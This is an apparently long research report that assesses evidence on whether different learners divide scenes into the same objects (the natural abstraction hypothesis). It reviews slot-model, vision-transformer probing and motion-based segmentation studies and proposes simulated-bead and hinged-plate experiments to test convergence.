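One design, MONet, split objects less when each was painted a single colour, and merged different objects less when they had distinctive textures. It had apparently learned to detect patches of similar colour. The newly sighted people in India also split stationary objects where their colour changed.

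The models grouped by colour without having received the information that makes a cup a natural unit, so their failure does not clearly count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. A still image contains no motion, and an ordinary collection of photographs seldom shows the same cup in two places, so the argument from shared motion gives no reason to expect a learner to find the cup. The result counts more clearly against the claim that any learner able to reproduce its observations will find objects, since patches of colour are also a reasonable way to compress a photograph.

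Later work supports the view that the method is at least partly to blame. *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (Yang and Yang, 2023) extended the analysis to backgrounds and again found that existing methods failed. But *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) gave a slot model features from a network already trained on other images. The model then found meaningful groups in ordinary photographs, while standard slot attention found none, however many slots it had.

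The objects may have come from those borrowed features. Yang and Yang had suggested borrowing features as a remedy, but warned that such features often come from collections in which each picture shows mainly one object. The objection about photographers' choices therefore applies here too. They also suggested using motion, which is less open to that objection.

### Too many slots and too few

Researchers must also choose how many slots a slot model uses, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that this number can determine what the model treats as an object. They used precision and recall to distinguish splitting objects from merging them. Precision is the share of pixel pairs grouped by the model that belong to one object. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from one object that the model groups together. Splitting every object into equal halves gives a precision of 1 and a recall of about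 0.5, and merging equal-sized objects in pairs reverses these values. The published scores also correct for agreement by chance.

The main test used CLEVR, a set of rendered images with up to ten simple solids, so eleven slots are enough to hold every object and the background. Models trained with many more slots kept high precision but lost recall because they split objects, often into recognisable parts such as the sides of a cube. Models trained with far too few slots lost both precision and recall, so they were merging some objects and splitting others.

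Someone who separates the sides of a cube and someone who sees one cube can still share a hierarchy, like the people who drew finer and coarser outlines on the same photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* similarly reports that, on photographs, extra slots divided things into parts and too few slots grouped related things together. But when Zimmermann and colleagues gave models too few slots, the models put parts of different objects into the same slot on several datasets, which conflicts with the ordinary grouping. This also weakens the expectation that a learner short of memory will track larger units, as a waiter might track trays instead of cups, though a failure of training could produce the same result.

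Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a slot model on three sets of videos, and it too split objects when it had too many slots. The lack of motion in still images therefore can't explain all such failures. The model may have split objects because its task was still to reproduce pixels. It could do this well with half a cup in each slot, since nothing in the task penalised storing the same movement twice.

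How accurately a model redrew a scene was also a poor guide to how well it found the objects. In the CLEVR models, redrawing accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the overall grouping score. A model that splits a cup across slots can draw it as well as one that keeps it whole, so a researcher couldn't find the right number of slots by picking the model that drew most accurately.

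Changing the task helped more than changing the network. When models had to predict how a scene would look from a different viewpoint, they became much less sensitive to the number of slots. Recall dropped noticeably only when there were far too many, such as 48 slots for scenes that needed five. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this is because the parts of an object never change viewpoint separately, so a model gains nothing by splitting them. In this report's terms, the parts share a position and orientation, and the new task makes that shared information useful. This doesn't by itself explain why the models kept different objects apart, since a change of viewpoint affects everything in a still scene at once.

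The number of slots matters less after training. A model trained with about the right number did almost as well when the researchers added more. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) found a similar result with a model trained on real videos. The model was trained with seven slots and tested with one to twelve. It got steadily worse with fewer slots but still did fairly well with more. Extra slots can stay empty if the model has already learned what a unit is. But Zimmermann and colleagues also found that no later adjustment could fix a model trained with a badly chosen number.

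They conclude that dividing an image into objects is ill-defined without some further signal, since one task may require counting trees and another counting leaves. When they supplied such a signal by giving the models boxes around the objects in a video's first frame, the models split objects less. This supports the view that the level at which we divide a scene into objects depends on our purpose. It is much weaker evidence that the boundaries themselves depend on our purpose, because the boxes marked objects that were already in the simulation.

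### Same-object information in pretrained networks

Slots make a network divide a scene into a fixed number of pieces. Most vision networks have no slots, so any grouping they contain must have developed because it helped with the task. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for grouping in one such type of network, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into small square patches, describes each with a list of numbers, and revises each list over a series of layers using information from the other patches.

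The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal numbers without changing the network. It received the descriptions of two patches, x and y, and estimated the probability that they belonged to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The expression xᵀWy multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, so the probe can respond to particular combinations of features. This probe worked much better than one that added up evidence from each patch, and better than one that assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes.

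Always answering "different objects" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The table compares four networks of the same size class with that baseline.

| Network and training task | Probe accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2: describe altered views of an image alike | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised: name the main object in an image | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP: match images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
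| MAE: fill in hidden parts of an image | 76.3% | 14% |

This order is some evidence against the argument from shared information. MAE is trained to predict missing patches from visible ones, which directly rewards using what the parts of an image share, yet it had the weakest same-object signal. A defender of the argument could reply that neighbouring patches share a lot, such as lighting and texture, that continues past an object's edge. MAE may also store which patches belong to the same object in a form that this probe can't read. Either way, learning to predict one part of an image from another isn't enough to make object membership easy to find inside a network.

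The tasks that worked better may depend more on human choices. Li and colleagues point out that labels in the supervised training set name each image's dominant object and captions give objects symbolic names. They suggest that DINOv2 learns features that persist across altered views of an image because those views contain the same objects. This explanation is closer to the argument for natural abstraction, though what DINOv2 learns may also depend on how photographers framed the images.

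DINOv2 seems to use the signal. Shuffling the part of each description that the probe relied on lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2% and raised the network's error on its own training task by about 9%. In one image, the probe distinguished overlapping deer and linked separate visible regions of the same deer. This resembles what four-month-olds did with the rod behind the block, although the network had only a still picture.

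However, the probe trained on objects that people had labelled. Its success shows that a simple calculation can recover the boundaries people put around objects from the network, but a similar calculation might also recover other groupings.

The network's layers also group things differently. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers linked patches with similar surfaces, the middle layers distinguished one car from the next, and the later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. A single network can therefore represent individuals in some layers and kinds in later ones, which is another reason to keep evidence about the two separate.

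Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined whether the signal covers whole objects. Two patches chosen from one object are usually close together, so a probe could score well by linking neighbours. Singal compared pairs at different distances within objects of similar size. For the largest objects in one test of DINOv3, the probe gave patches less than three patch-widths apart a 0.74 probability of belonging together, but gave those more than 22 apart only 0.50. The decline approximately followed this curve:

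P(same object) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches and c is the level at which the decline stops. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43, so the part of the signal that depends on distance shrank by nearly two-thirds every 5.5 patches. CLIP's signal declined in much the same way, while MAE's was again close to chance.

The floor probably depends largely on the kind of object, so it may not show that the network represents distant parts as belonging together. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance. Simply comparing how similar the patches were gave a gap less than half as large. The network may therefore link the two ends of a bus partly because both look like parts of a bus, and that resemblance would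 also link them to another bus behind it.

This substantially qualifies Li and colleagues' result. For a rigid cup, the far side of the rim indicates the cup's position as well as a neighbouring patch does, so a learner that represented the cup's trajectory should link its patches however far apart they are. Linking patches through local similarity and knowledge of kinds is a much weaker achievement than representing a trajectory. However, the test used still images, which don't show trajectory, and it comes from one independent researcher's preprint. It also compared training tasks using only one layer and one probe per network.

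Singal also found that the probe linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as readily as it linked two patches of the whole. The networks therefore seem to represent a mug more as a single object than as a collection of parts. But the probe was trained on labels for whole objects, which may explain why it grouped patches that way.

### What moves when pushed

Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, used motion instead of human labels to teach a network which pairs of points in a scene belong together. The network then divided still images into objects considerably better than earlier methods that learned without labels, both in artificial scenes and in footage of robots. A learner can therefore use moving scenes to learn cues that also work for objects at rest, as infants seem to do.

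*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) defines a segment as whatever moves together when something pushes it. The paper's model, SpelkeNet, learned from internet videos to predict how each part of an image would move. To find an object, the researchers choose a point that the model predicts is likely to move and add a "virtual poke", an arrow giving that point a direction and speed. They also specify that the camera is still, because otherwise the whole image might move. The model then predicts how the rest of the image would move.

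One poke may have several plausible results. If someone pulls a person's hand, the hand may move alone or the whole person may follow. The researchers therefore repeat the process with different pokes and random choices, and score each pixel u by how well its motion matches the poke:

score(u) = average over pokes of (poke · predicted motion at u)

The dot product multiplies the two points' horizontal movements, multiplies their vertical movements, and adds the results. If a poke moves a point on a cup four pixels to the right, another point on the cup that moves the same way scores 16, and a point on the table that stays put scores zero. A standard procedure called Otsu's method then finds the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones.

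The mathematics of natural latents doesn't specify such a cut-off. If most scores are either high or near zero, nearly any cut-off gives the same object, as a defender of natural abstraction would hope. But Otsu's method always returns a cut-off, even when the scores vary smoothly without a gap, so its outlines don't show that the scores divide neatly. The distribution of scores would be more informative than the outlines.

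To test SpelkeNet, Venkatesh and colleagues built a benchmark from scenes of robots handling things and photographs in which people had already outlined everything. They removed the outlines of regions such as sky and ground, and of things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. SpelkeNet matched the remaining outlines better than DINO or the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model trained on labelled outlines. SpelkeNet learned without outlines, so the agreement is good evidence that predicting motion leads to units similar to those people pick out. But the benchmark excludes fixtures and scenery, which account for many of the cases where people and models might disagree about what counts as an object.

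SAM's different answers aren't necessarily mistakes. It often marks a logo on a bottle, a shadow or a camera lens as a separate region. These look distinct, but they don't normally move separately. SAM can also offer several masks for one click, because a user who clicks on a logo could mean the logo or the bottle. If those masks nest, SAM and SpelkeNet differ mainly in level, and the right level depends on the user's purpose. But SAM learned from outlines made by people, so its hierarchy partly reflects human judgements and adds little independent evidence that other learners would find the same one.

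Which outlines worked better depended on the task. When Venkatesh and colleagues used image-editing programs to move an object within a photograph, SpelkeNet's segments gave more realistic results than SAM's, as one would expect from segments defined by movement. SAM would work better for erasing a logo.

Pushing things also doesn't divide a scene into objects as neatly as the definition suggests. Venkatesh and colleagues imagine a robot clearing a table, which must learn that a plate and its contents move as a unit while a napkin resting on the plate is separate. But pushing the plate moves the napkin too, while pushing the napkin leaves the plate behind, so what moves together depends on which one the robot pushes. The robot could treat two things as separate if any push separates them, but then the food would be separate from the plate, and so would any piece that a hard enough push would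 break off.

Robots that push with very different strengths would still find the whole cup, because sliding a cup takes far less force than snapping off its handle. A sandcastle has no such gap between the force that moves it and the force that breaks it, so a gentle robot and a clumsy one might disagree about whether it is an object at all.

Methods that rely on predicted motion in an image also can't separate a cup from its shadow, because the shadow moves when the cup does. Methods that recover motion in three dimensions can instead use the fixed distances between an object's parts. SIRE (2025) learned rigidity from video, and *MoSE3* (2026) trains a network to give each pixel an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for pixels on the same rigid body. Some of its training clips have labels describing how each body moves and turns. For others, it uses only the tracked positions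 of points in three dimensions, and if the distance between two points stays the same, it treats that as a sign that they are on the same body.

This is almost the same test that separated the cup from the spoon in the moving-particles example, even when the cup turned. *MoSE3* uses it without labels for rigid bodies, which shows that ordinary tracking data contains the necessary signal. But the designers made the network look for preserved distances, so *MoSE3* can't show that a learner would come to rely on them by itself.

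### Prediction without explicit objects

If objects are the natural way to summarise a scene, we might expect a model that predicts scenes well to need them. Piloto and colleagues (2022) built a model of intuitive physics, people's everyday expectations about how things behave, around separate objects. They gave it masks showing which pixels belonged to each object. Its success can show that objects are useful for prediction, but not that a learner would find them on its own, because the masks already marked where each object ended.

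*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that has no object slots and receives no object masks. V-JEPA learns from natural videos by predicting a learned description of each hidden region instead of its pixels. Intuitive physics here includes expecting objects not to vanish, pass through obstacles or change shape for no reason. The researchers compared the model's prediction errors on possible and impossible videos from three sets of tests. The errors were significantly larger for the impossible events, so the researchers could use them to tell which of two videos was impossible.

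The result is strong evidence against the view that a learner must start with built-in knowledge of objects to acquire such expectations. It is weaker evidence about whether V-JEPA represents objects. DINOv2 developed a same-object signal without being designed to, and V-JEPA could have developed something similar. If the theorem about translation applies to V-JEPA, the model should contain enough information to recover a cup's trajectory, but perhaps no separate component for the cup.

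Tests of intuitive physics are also fairly insensitive to where a model draws the boundaries between objects. Suppose a cup goes behind a screen and doesn't come out. A model would make a large error whether it expected a cup, a cup joined to its saucer, or just some white patches to reappear. Good performance therefore supports the claim that learners pick up lasting regularities in the motion of matter, but it doesn't show that they divide the matter in the same places.

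Researchers disagree about whether video is enough. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that video may not be. The ability to act would probably be the most useful addition for finding boundaries, since a learner that can push a cup doesn't have to wait for somebody else to move it. SpelkeNet offers a partial substitute, because a network trained on enough videos of other things moving can predict what a push would do to a cup it has only seen standing still.

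## What rendered-scene experiments could settle

Vision networks usually learn from scenes that people filmed or that a program built from a list of objects. Either way, someone's idea of what counts as an object may have shaped the images. An experimenter could avoid this by simulating loose particles and choosing the forces between them, without specifying any objects. If very different learners still divided the resulting scenes in the same places, the agreement couldn't come from a photographer's choices or a list of objects.

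### Following a wave

Wentworth suggested testing his flower criterion on a wave, which is hard to track for the same reasons as a flower. A wave's matter changes as it travels, obstacles and friction alter its shape, and similar waves may be nearby.

A pulse travelling along a stretched string illustrates the test. On an ideal string, the pulse keeps its profile, which we can describe with 100 unrelated eight-bit numbers. If the boundary stays where the pulse started, the summary needs all 800 bits because the same profile later appears outside, whereas the summary can be empty if the boundary moves with the pulse and keeps the profile inside. The criterion therefore tracks a pulse easily. An eddy is harder to track because it has little lasting detail.

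Two pulses that meet are a harder case. They pass through each other unchanged, but while they overlap, the same stretch of string carries both, so no boundary around a region can separate them. Wentworth's boundaries divide variables rather than space, so they could still separate the pulses. A learner can combine the string's slope and speed at each point into one quantity that travels left and another that travels right, and the pulses never mix when described this way. A learner that could only sort places on the string into inside and outside would lose track of the pulses when they crossed. Two learners might therefore find different waves because they started with different variables.

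One reader warned that a wave is such a clean example that it might not raise some of the difficulties, such as the one about petals.

Beck and Ramstead's simulation of a burning fuse is the closest thing to a wave test so far, and they count travelling waves among the things a moving blanket can describe. But their algorithm doesn't compare the summaries that neighbouring boundaries need, so the simulation doesn't test Wentworth's criterion.

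### Measurements in simulations so far

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth aimed to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment and output them in a standard form. He proposed to check whether a short summary of one part of a simulated system can capture the information about it that matters far away, whether such summaries match human concepts, and whether learners trained in the same simulations come to use them.

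He began with a network of 50,000 variables spread over a plane, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. He picked patches of about 110 variables and calculated how many numbers it would take to summarise everything in one patch that was relevant to a distant patch. In a typical run, it took at most seven or eight, and probably about three. Two of those numbers were nearly the same whichever distant patch he used. As he enlarged a patch, the number of variables on its edge grew but the summary didn't, so the summary was much shorter than the patch's Markov blanket.

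This supports the claim that short summaries are common, but it also shows that having one doesn't make something an object. Wentworth chose the patches at random in a network that contained no objects, and they still had short summaries. An object would need a shorter summary than regions with slightly different boundaries, and he didn't compare those. He also chose the connection strengths carefully. With much weaker connections, noise erases all information over a distance, and with much stronger ones, the whole network varies together.

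*A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* used gravity, which reaches across any distance. Its code scatters 500 particles in one cube and 450 in another, two side-lengths away along each axis, and calculates how slightly moving the first group would change the gravitational potential at each particle in the second. A handful of combinations of the first group's 1,500 coordinates give the effect to within roughly 14%, and about 120 give it to the limit of the computer's precision.

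Between those two levels, the precision improved in steps. We would expect something like this from the usual mathematical description of a distant cluster's gravity, which adds finer and finer corrections. The first correction needs three numbers, the second five, the third seven and so on, so the first ten need 120 in total.

The result shows that a force can reach a long way and still carry little detail, which matters for the argument from local interaction. It also bears on whether summaries have natural sizes. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that the useful question is how much information each extra number adds, and noted that the returns might diminish without any clear bend in the curve. The gravity test has several clear bends, so learners that needed different levels of precision could stop at different ones and have summaries of different lengths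 for the same cluster.

Neither test looked for the boundaries of objects, but Wentworth suggested one that would. It involves simulating an elastic object such as a piece of jelly, calculating how every final position depends on every initial one, and checking whether each main pattern of dependence belongs to one recognisable component. A reader built a simple version in which springs joined five particles into a group of three and a group of two. In later simulations with hundreds of particles, the calculated effects of tiny changes grew enormously, even when the objects looked stable. Wentworth suspected that the particles were moving chaotically on a small scale, but neither he nor the reader was sure.

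Chaos also ended Wentworth's wider plan to approximate complicated systems with simple linear ones. His six-month update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that a linear approximation describes only a small region of a system's possible states. Chaos depends on how the system leaves that region and returns to it, so a linear approximation can't show which information chaos will destroy.

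Wentworth turned to theory, and his main result was what he called the Telephone Theorem. It concerns layers of variables nested around an object, each separating what is inside it from what is outside. Information about the object cannot increase from one layer to the next one out, so it must eventually level off. The information that survives indefinitely must be in quantities that are exactly equal in different places or at different times, like the total energy of a sealed gas. A program can look for such quantities by solving equations, which is much easier than adding up probabilities over every possible state. Wentworth felt he was close to a program that could take a simulation and output its natural abstractions.

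John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) doesn't list such a program among the results so far. It describes natural latents as the main foothold and proposes training several kinds of network on images or video to see whether their representations converge. It calls that side of the work wide open.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* lists cases for testing the theory, namely balls in general, a particular ball named Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs, a particular dog named Fido, monogamy and consciousness. A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, discusses why the theory describes concepts in terms of probability. The list includes no measurements, and most of its cases are kinds. A reader of *The Plan* complained that the theory lumps particular rigid bodies together with categories such as trees, which is a good reason to start with a particular object like Bluey.

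### Matter without a list of objects

An experimenter could simulate a few thousand beads that attract one another at short range and repel one another when pressed together. As the beads cooled, they would form clumps of many sizes, and the program would record their positions and forces but not which clump each bead belonged to. It should draw every bead separately, because a smooth skin around each clump would mark its boundary in advance. It should also place the cameras at random. This design would be less circular than theorems that assume one slot per object, though choosing a short-range attraction still makes clumps likely.

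In ordinary scenes, the possible causes of agreement come together. The parts of a cup hold on to one another, usually match in colour, move together and touch. A learner that relied on any one of these would find the cup, so the experiment has to vary them separately:

| Property | How to vary it |
|---|---|
| Coupling | Strengthen or weaken the bonds between beads |
| Shared colour | Paint each clump one colour, or paint patches that run across clumps |
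| Shared motion | Move the beads with independent kicks, or with a current that sweeps separate clumps along together |
| Reach of forces | Let forces act only on contact, over several bead-widths, or across the whole scene |

Combining five coupling strengths, two ways of painting, two sources of motion and three reaches gives 60 kinds of scene. The current matters because it can make two separate clumps move exactly as if they were joined, and the difference appears only when something pushes one of them.

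The next step would be to vary what learners do and what they sense. Each learner could predict the next moment of a scene, predict the result of a push, or drag a chosen bead to a target with as little force as possible. It would get a colour image, only the distance to each surface, or readings from simulated fingertips. Three tasks, three sensors and three resolutions for each sensor would make 27 combinations.

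The learners should also differ in design, and could include a slot model, a vision transformer, a network that passes messages between neighbouring patches, and a search for short programs, which would probably need smaller scenes. The program search is there because of how networks learn. As another reader of *The Plan* pointed out, training changes a network in small steps, so the network can usually learn a complicated solution only if it can build it from pieces that each reduce its errors. Two networks might therefore agree because the same solution was easy for both to reach, rather than because it was the best description of the scene.

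Five random starting points for each design would make 540 training runs. Repeating them with a second collection of scenes, in which colour usually matched the clumps as it does in everyday life, would show whether learners use colour only when it is a good guide to what holds together. This would bring the total to 1,080 runs, less than a tenth of the number of models that Locatello and colleagues trained, although each run would need much more computation.

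### Two hinged plates

The hardest cases for any account of objects are those between one body and two. Suppose a hinge joins two plates. At each step, they make the same move with probability c, and otherwise they move independently. Each plate has three possible moves, all equally likely. Independent plates still match a third of the time by chance, so:

probability that the moves match = c + (1 − c)/3 = (1 + 2c)/3

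Each plate's move has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At c = 0.5, the second plate matches the first with probability 2/3 and makes each of the other two moves with probability 1/6. Someone who has seen the first plate move is therefore still uncertain about the second by 1.25 bits, which means that the plates share 0.33 bits. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| c | Probability of a match | Bits shared per step | Bits left unknown about the second plate |
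|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0 |

A learner that treats the plates as two unrelated objects ignores the information they share, so the third column gives its mediation error. A learner that treats them as one object and records only the first plate's path has the error in the fourth column. The errors are equal at about c = 0.76, but this is a natural threshold only if a bit of each kind of error matters equally, which the theory doesn't require. A learner with plenty of memory can avoid the choice by recording both paths and how often they match.

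A task can supply a threshold. Suppose a learner may either check the second plate at a cost of k, or assume that it moved with the first and lose L whenever this is wrong. The assumption is wrong with probability 2(1 − c)/3, so it pays when:

c > 1 − 3k/(2L)

If the penalty for a mistake is twice the penalty for a check, the learner should treat the plates as one whenever c is above 0.25. The threshold rises to 0.85 if the penalty for a mistake is ten times as large, and to 0.985 if it is a hundred times as large. This is a precise version of the claim that boundaries depend on purpose. A defender of natural abstraction could reply that all these learners face the same facts about the hinge and differ only in when they should skip the check.

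The experiment would train learners on plates with many values of c and find the value at which each one switches from storing two paths to storing one. Predictions alone couldn't reveal the switch, because an accurate learner's estimate of the probability of a match rises in a straight line from a third to one. Any jump would have to be in how the learner stores the pair.

If every design switched between 0.7 and 0.8 whatever the task, learners would share a threshold that the theory doesn't explain. If the switching points ranged from 0.3 to 0.95, the number of objects would depend on the learner for most loosely joined things. Some learners might never switch, and instead link the two paths more and more closely. That would fit the view that being an object is a matter of degree, but not the view that natural abstractions form a discrete set.

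The value of c also leaves out timing. A loose hinge might slip at random on one step in ten, while a lid might stay on its pot for 900 steps and then come off for 100, and both could have c = 0.9. But a learner can usually tell whether the lid is on, so it can treat the lid and pot as one object while the lid is on and as two while it is off. When the learner knows this, the plates in the lid case share an average of 0.9 × 1.58, or 1.43 bits per step, compared with 1.16 for the loose hinge. At c = 0.5, the figures are 0.79 and 0.33. Learners should therefore agree more readily about lids than about loose hinges, and a study that used only one kind of timing would not show this difference.

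### Comparing learners with one another

The comparison should begin without human labels, which can bias a probe towards human boundaries. An experimenter could instead alter one part of a learner's internal description at a time and record which beads' predicted motion changes. Beads that respond to the same alterations belong to the same group for that learner. The experimenter could then compare two learners by how often they group the same pairs of beads, after correcting for chance.

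In a slot model, the obvious parts to alter are the slots, though the number of slots can affect the result. A transformer has no such ready-made parts, so the experimenter has to choose what to alter. One option is the combinations of internal numbers that most affect its predictions, but a convincing result would have to hold for several choices.

The scores also need baselines. Two runs of the same design from different random starts show roughly the most agreement to expect. Learners trained on beads with no bonds between them show how much agreement comes from the images alone. Comparisons should be limited to learners that predict about equally well, since the theorems on translation assume equal predictions and a network could disagree with the others just because it was badly trained. It would also help to count nested groupings separately from conflicting ones, as Martin and colleagues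 did with people's outlines.

Learners can agree about objects while describing them very differently. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that concepts depend on the job and tools at hand, using the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The example is good evidence that people can track different quantities on the same voyage, but not that navigators and anthropologists disagreed about where a real island ends. A score based on everything inside a learner would mix up differences in what learners track with disagreements about where objects end.

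People could watch the same videos and mark which beads belong together. If the learners agreed with one another but not with people, that would support convergence but count against Wentworth's further claim that the shared abstractions are the ones humans use.

### What each position predicts

The reader who asked about extra numbers also distinguished two versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the weaker version, short summaries are useful, and a learner with enough of them will probably have the human ones among them. In the stronger version, different learners use the same summaries. The two versions make different predictions, as do the rival explanations of why learners agree.

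| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learners share one discrete set of objects | Different designs form nearly the same groups and switch at nearly the same value of c | Learners that predict equally well switch at widely different values |
| Short summaries are useful but not unique | Learners share some groups, and each also has many of its own | Learners share almost none of their groups |
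| Shared motion explains the agreement | Agreement rises with c whatever the colours, and is poor for things that never move | Learners follow colour even when it is a bad guide to motion |
| Local interaction explains the agreement | Learners separate touching clumps at rest when little detail crosses between them | The amount of detail that crosses makes no difference once motion is held constant |
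| Boundaries depend on purpose | The switching point moves with the task, and moves more than it does between designs | The switching point stays the same across tasks |
| Boundaries depend on sensors and scale | Learners with colour, depth and touch form conflicting groups from the same scenes | Their groups match or nest whenever each sensor can detect the relevant surfaces |
| Human images explain the agreement | Agreement largely disappears with random cameras and unlisted matter | Agreement is as high as it is for photographs |

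Several of these positions could be right at once, so the experiments have to vary the properties in every combination. For example, a touch sensor can't detect colour, so repainting the clumps should not change how a touch-only learner groups them. If repainting changes how a camera-based learner groups them, the two learners will disagree about painted clumps and agree about plain ones. An experiment with only plain clumps would then wrongly suggest that sensors don't matter.

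Learners that only predict the next moment might merge two clumps that drift together in the current, while learners that predict the effects of pushes keep them apart. The difference in task could explain this directly. But the first kind may also have lacked evidence that the clumps can move separately, since only the second kind has to learn what a push would do. Retraining the first kind on scenes with collisions, without changing its task, would help to separate these explanations. If it then kept the clumps apart, the missing evidence would explain why it had merged them.

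Learners may also agree almost completely when c is near zero or one, but switch at intermediate values that depend on the task. Both sides could reasonably claim that this result supports them, and they would then disagree about how many things in the world have intermediate values of c.

### From simulated scenes to real ones

A simulation can't settle how many things lie in the middle, because the experimenter decides how often each value of c occurs. Suppose learners agree about 99% of the pairs near the ends of the range and 60% of those in the middle. If 5% of the simulated pairs are in the middle, overall agreement is 97%. If half of them are, it is just under 80%. The learners behave identically in both cases, so the overall figure would reflect the choice of scenes more than natural abstraction.

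A rendered scene may also be too small to test Wentworth's argument. The argument relies on noise to hide the detail inside an object, and half a litre of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules to produce that noise. In a scene with a few thousand beads, the movement of a single bead may have visible effects some distance away. If such a scene lacked short summaries, its small size might be the reason. Repeating the experiment with ten and then a hundred times as many beads would show whether the summaries stop growing as beads are added.

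The learners are also all human designs. Agreement among four designs would be better evidence than agreement among four versions of one, but it would still leave out most possible minds. Disagreement would be easier to interpret. If well-trained learners formed conflicting groups in a world where parts were tightly coupled, moved together and interacted only on contact, the premises would not be enough for convergence in any world. Agreement in the same world would show that the premises were enough for those learners, but not that cups and stones satisfy the premises.

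Checking the premises themselves requires measurements of real scenes. Researchers can already track many points on real surfaces through a video and recover their positions in three dimensions. They could take pairs of neighbouring points, such as two on one cup or one on a cup and one on the table, and count how often they move together. If nearly all pairs moved together either almost always or hardly more often than chance, few things would be in the disputed range. The cameras would need to be in places chosen at random, because people tend to film things while using them, and to run for long periods, because a spoon that nobody stirs during the recording would look like part of its cup.
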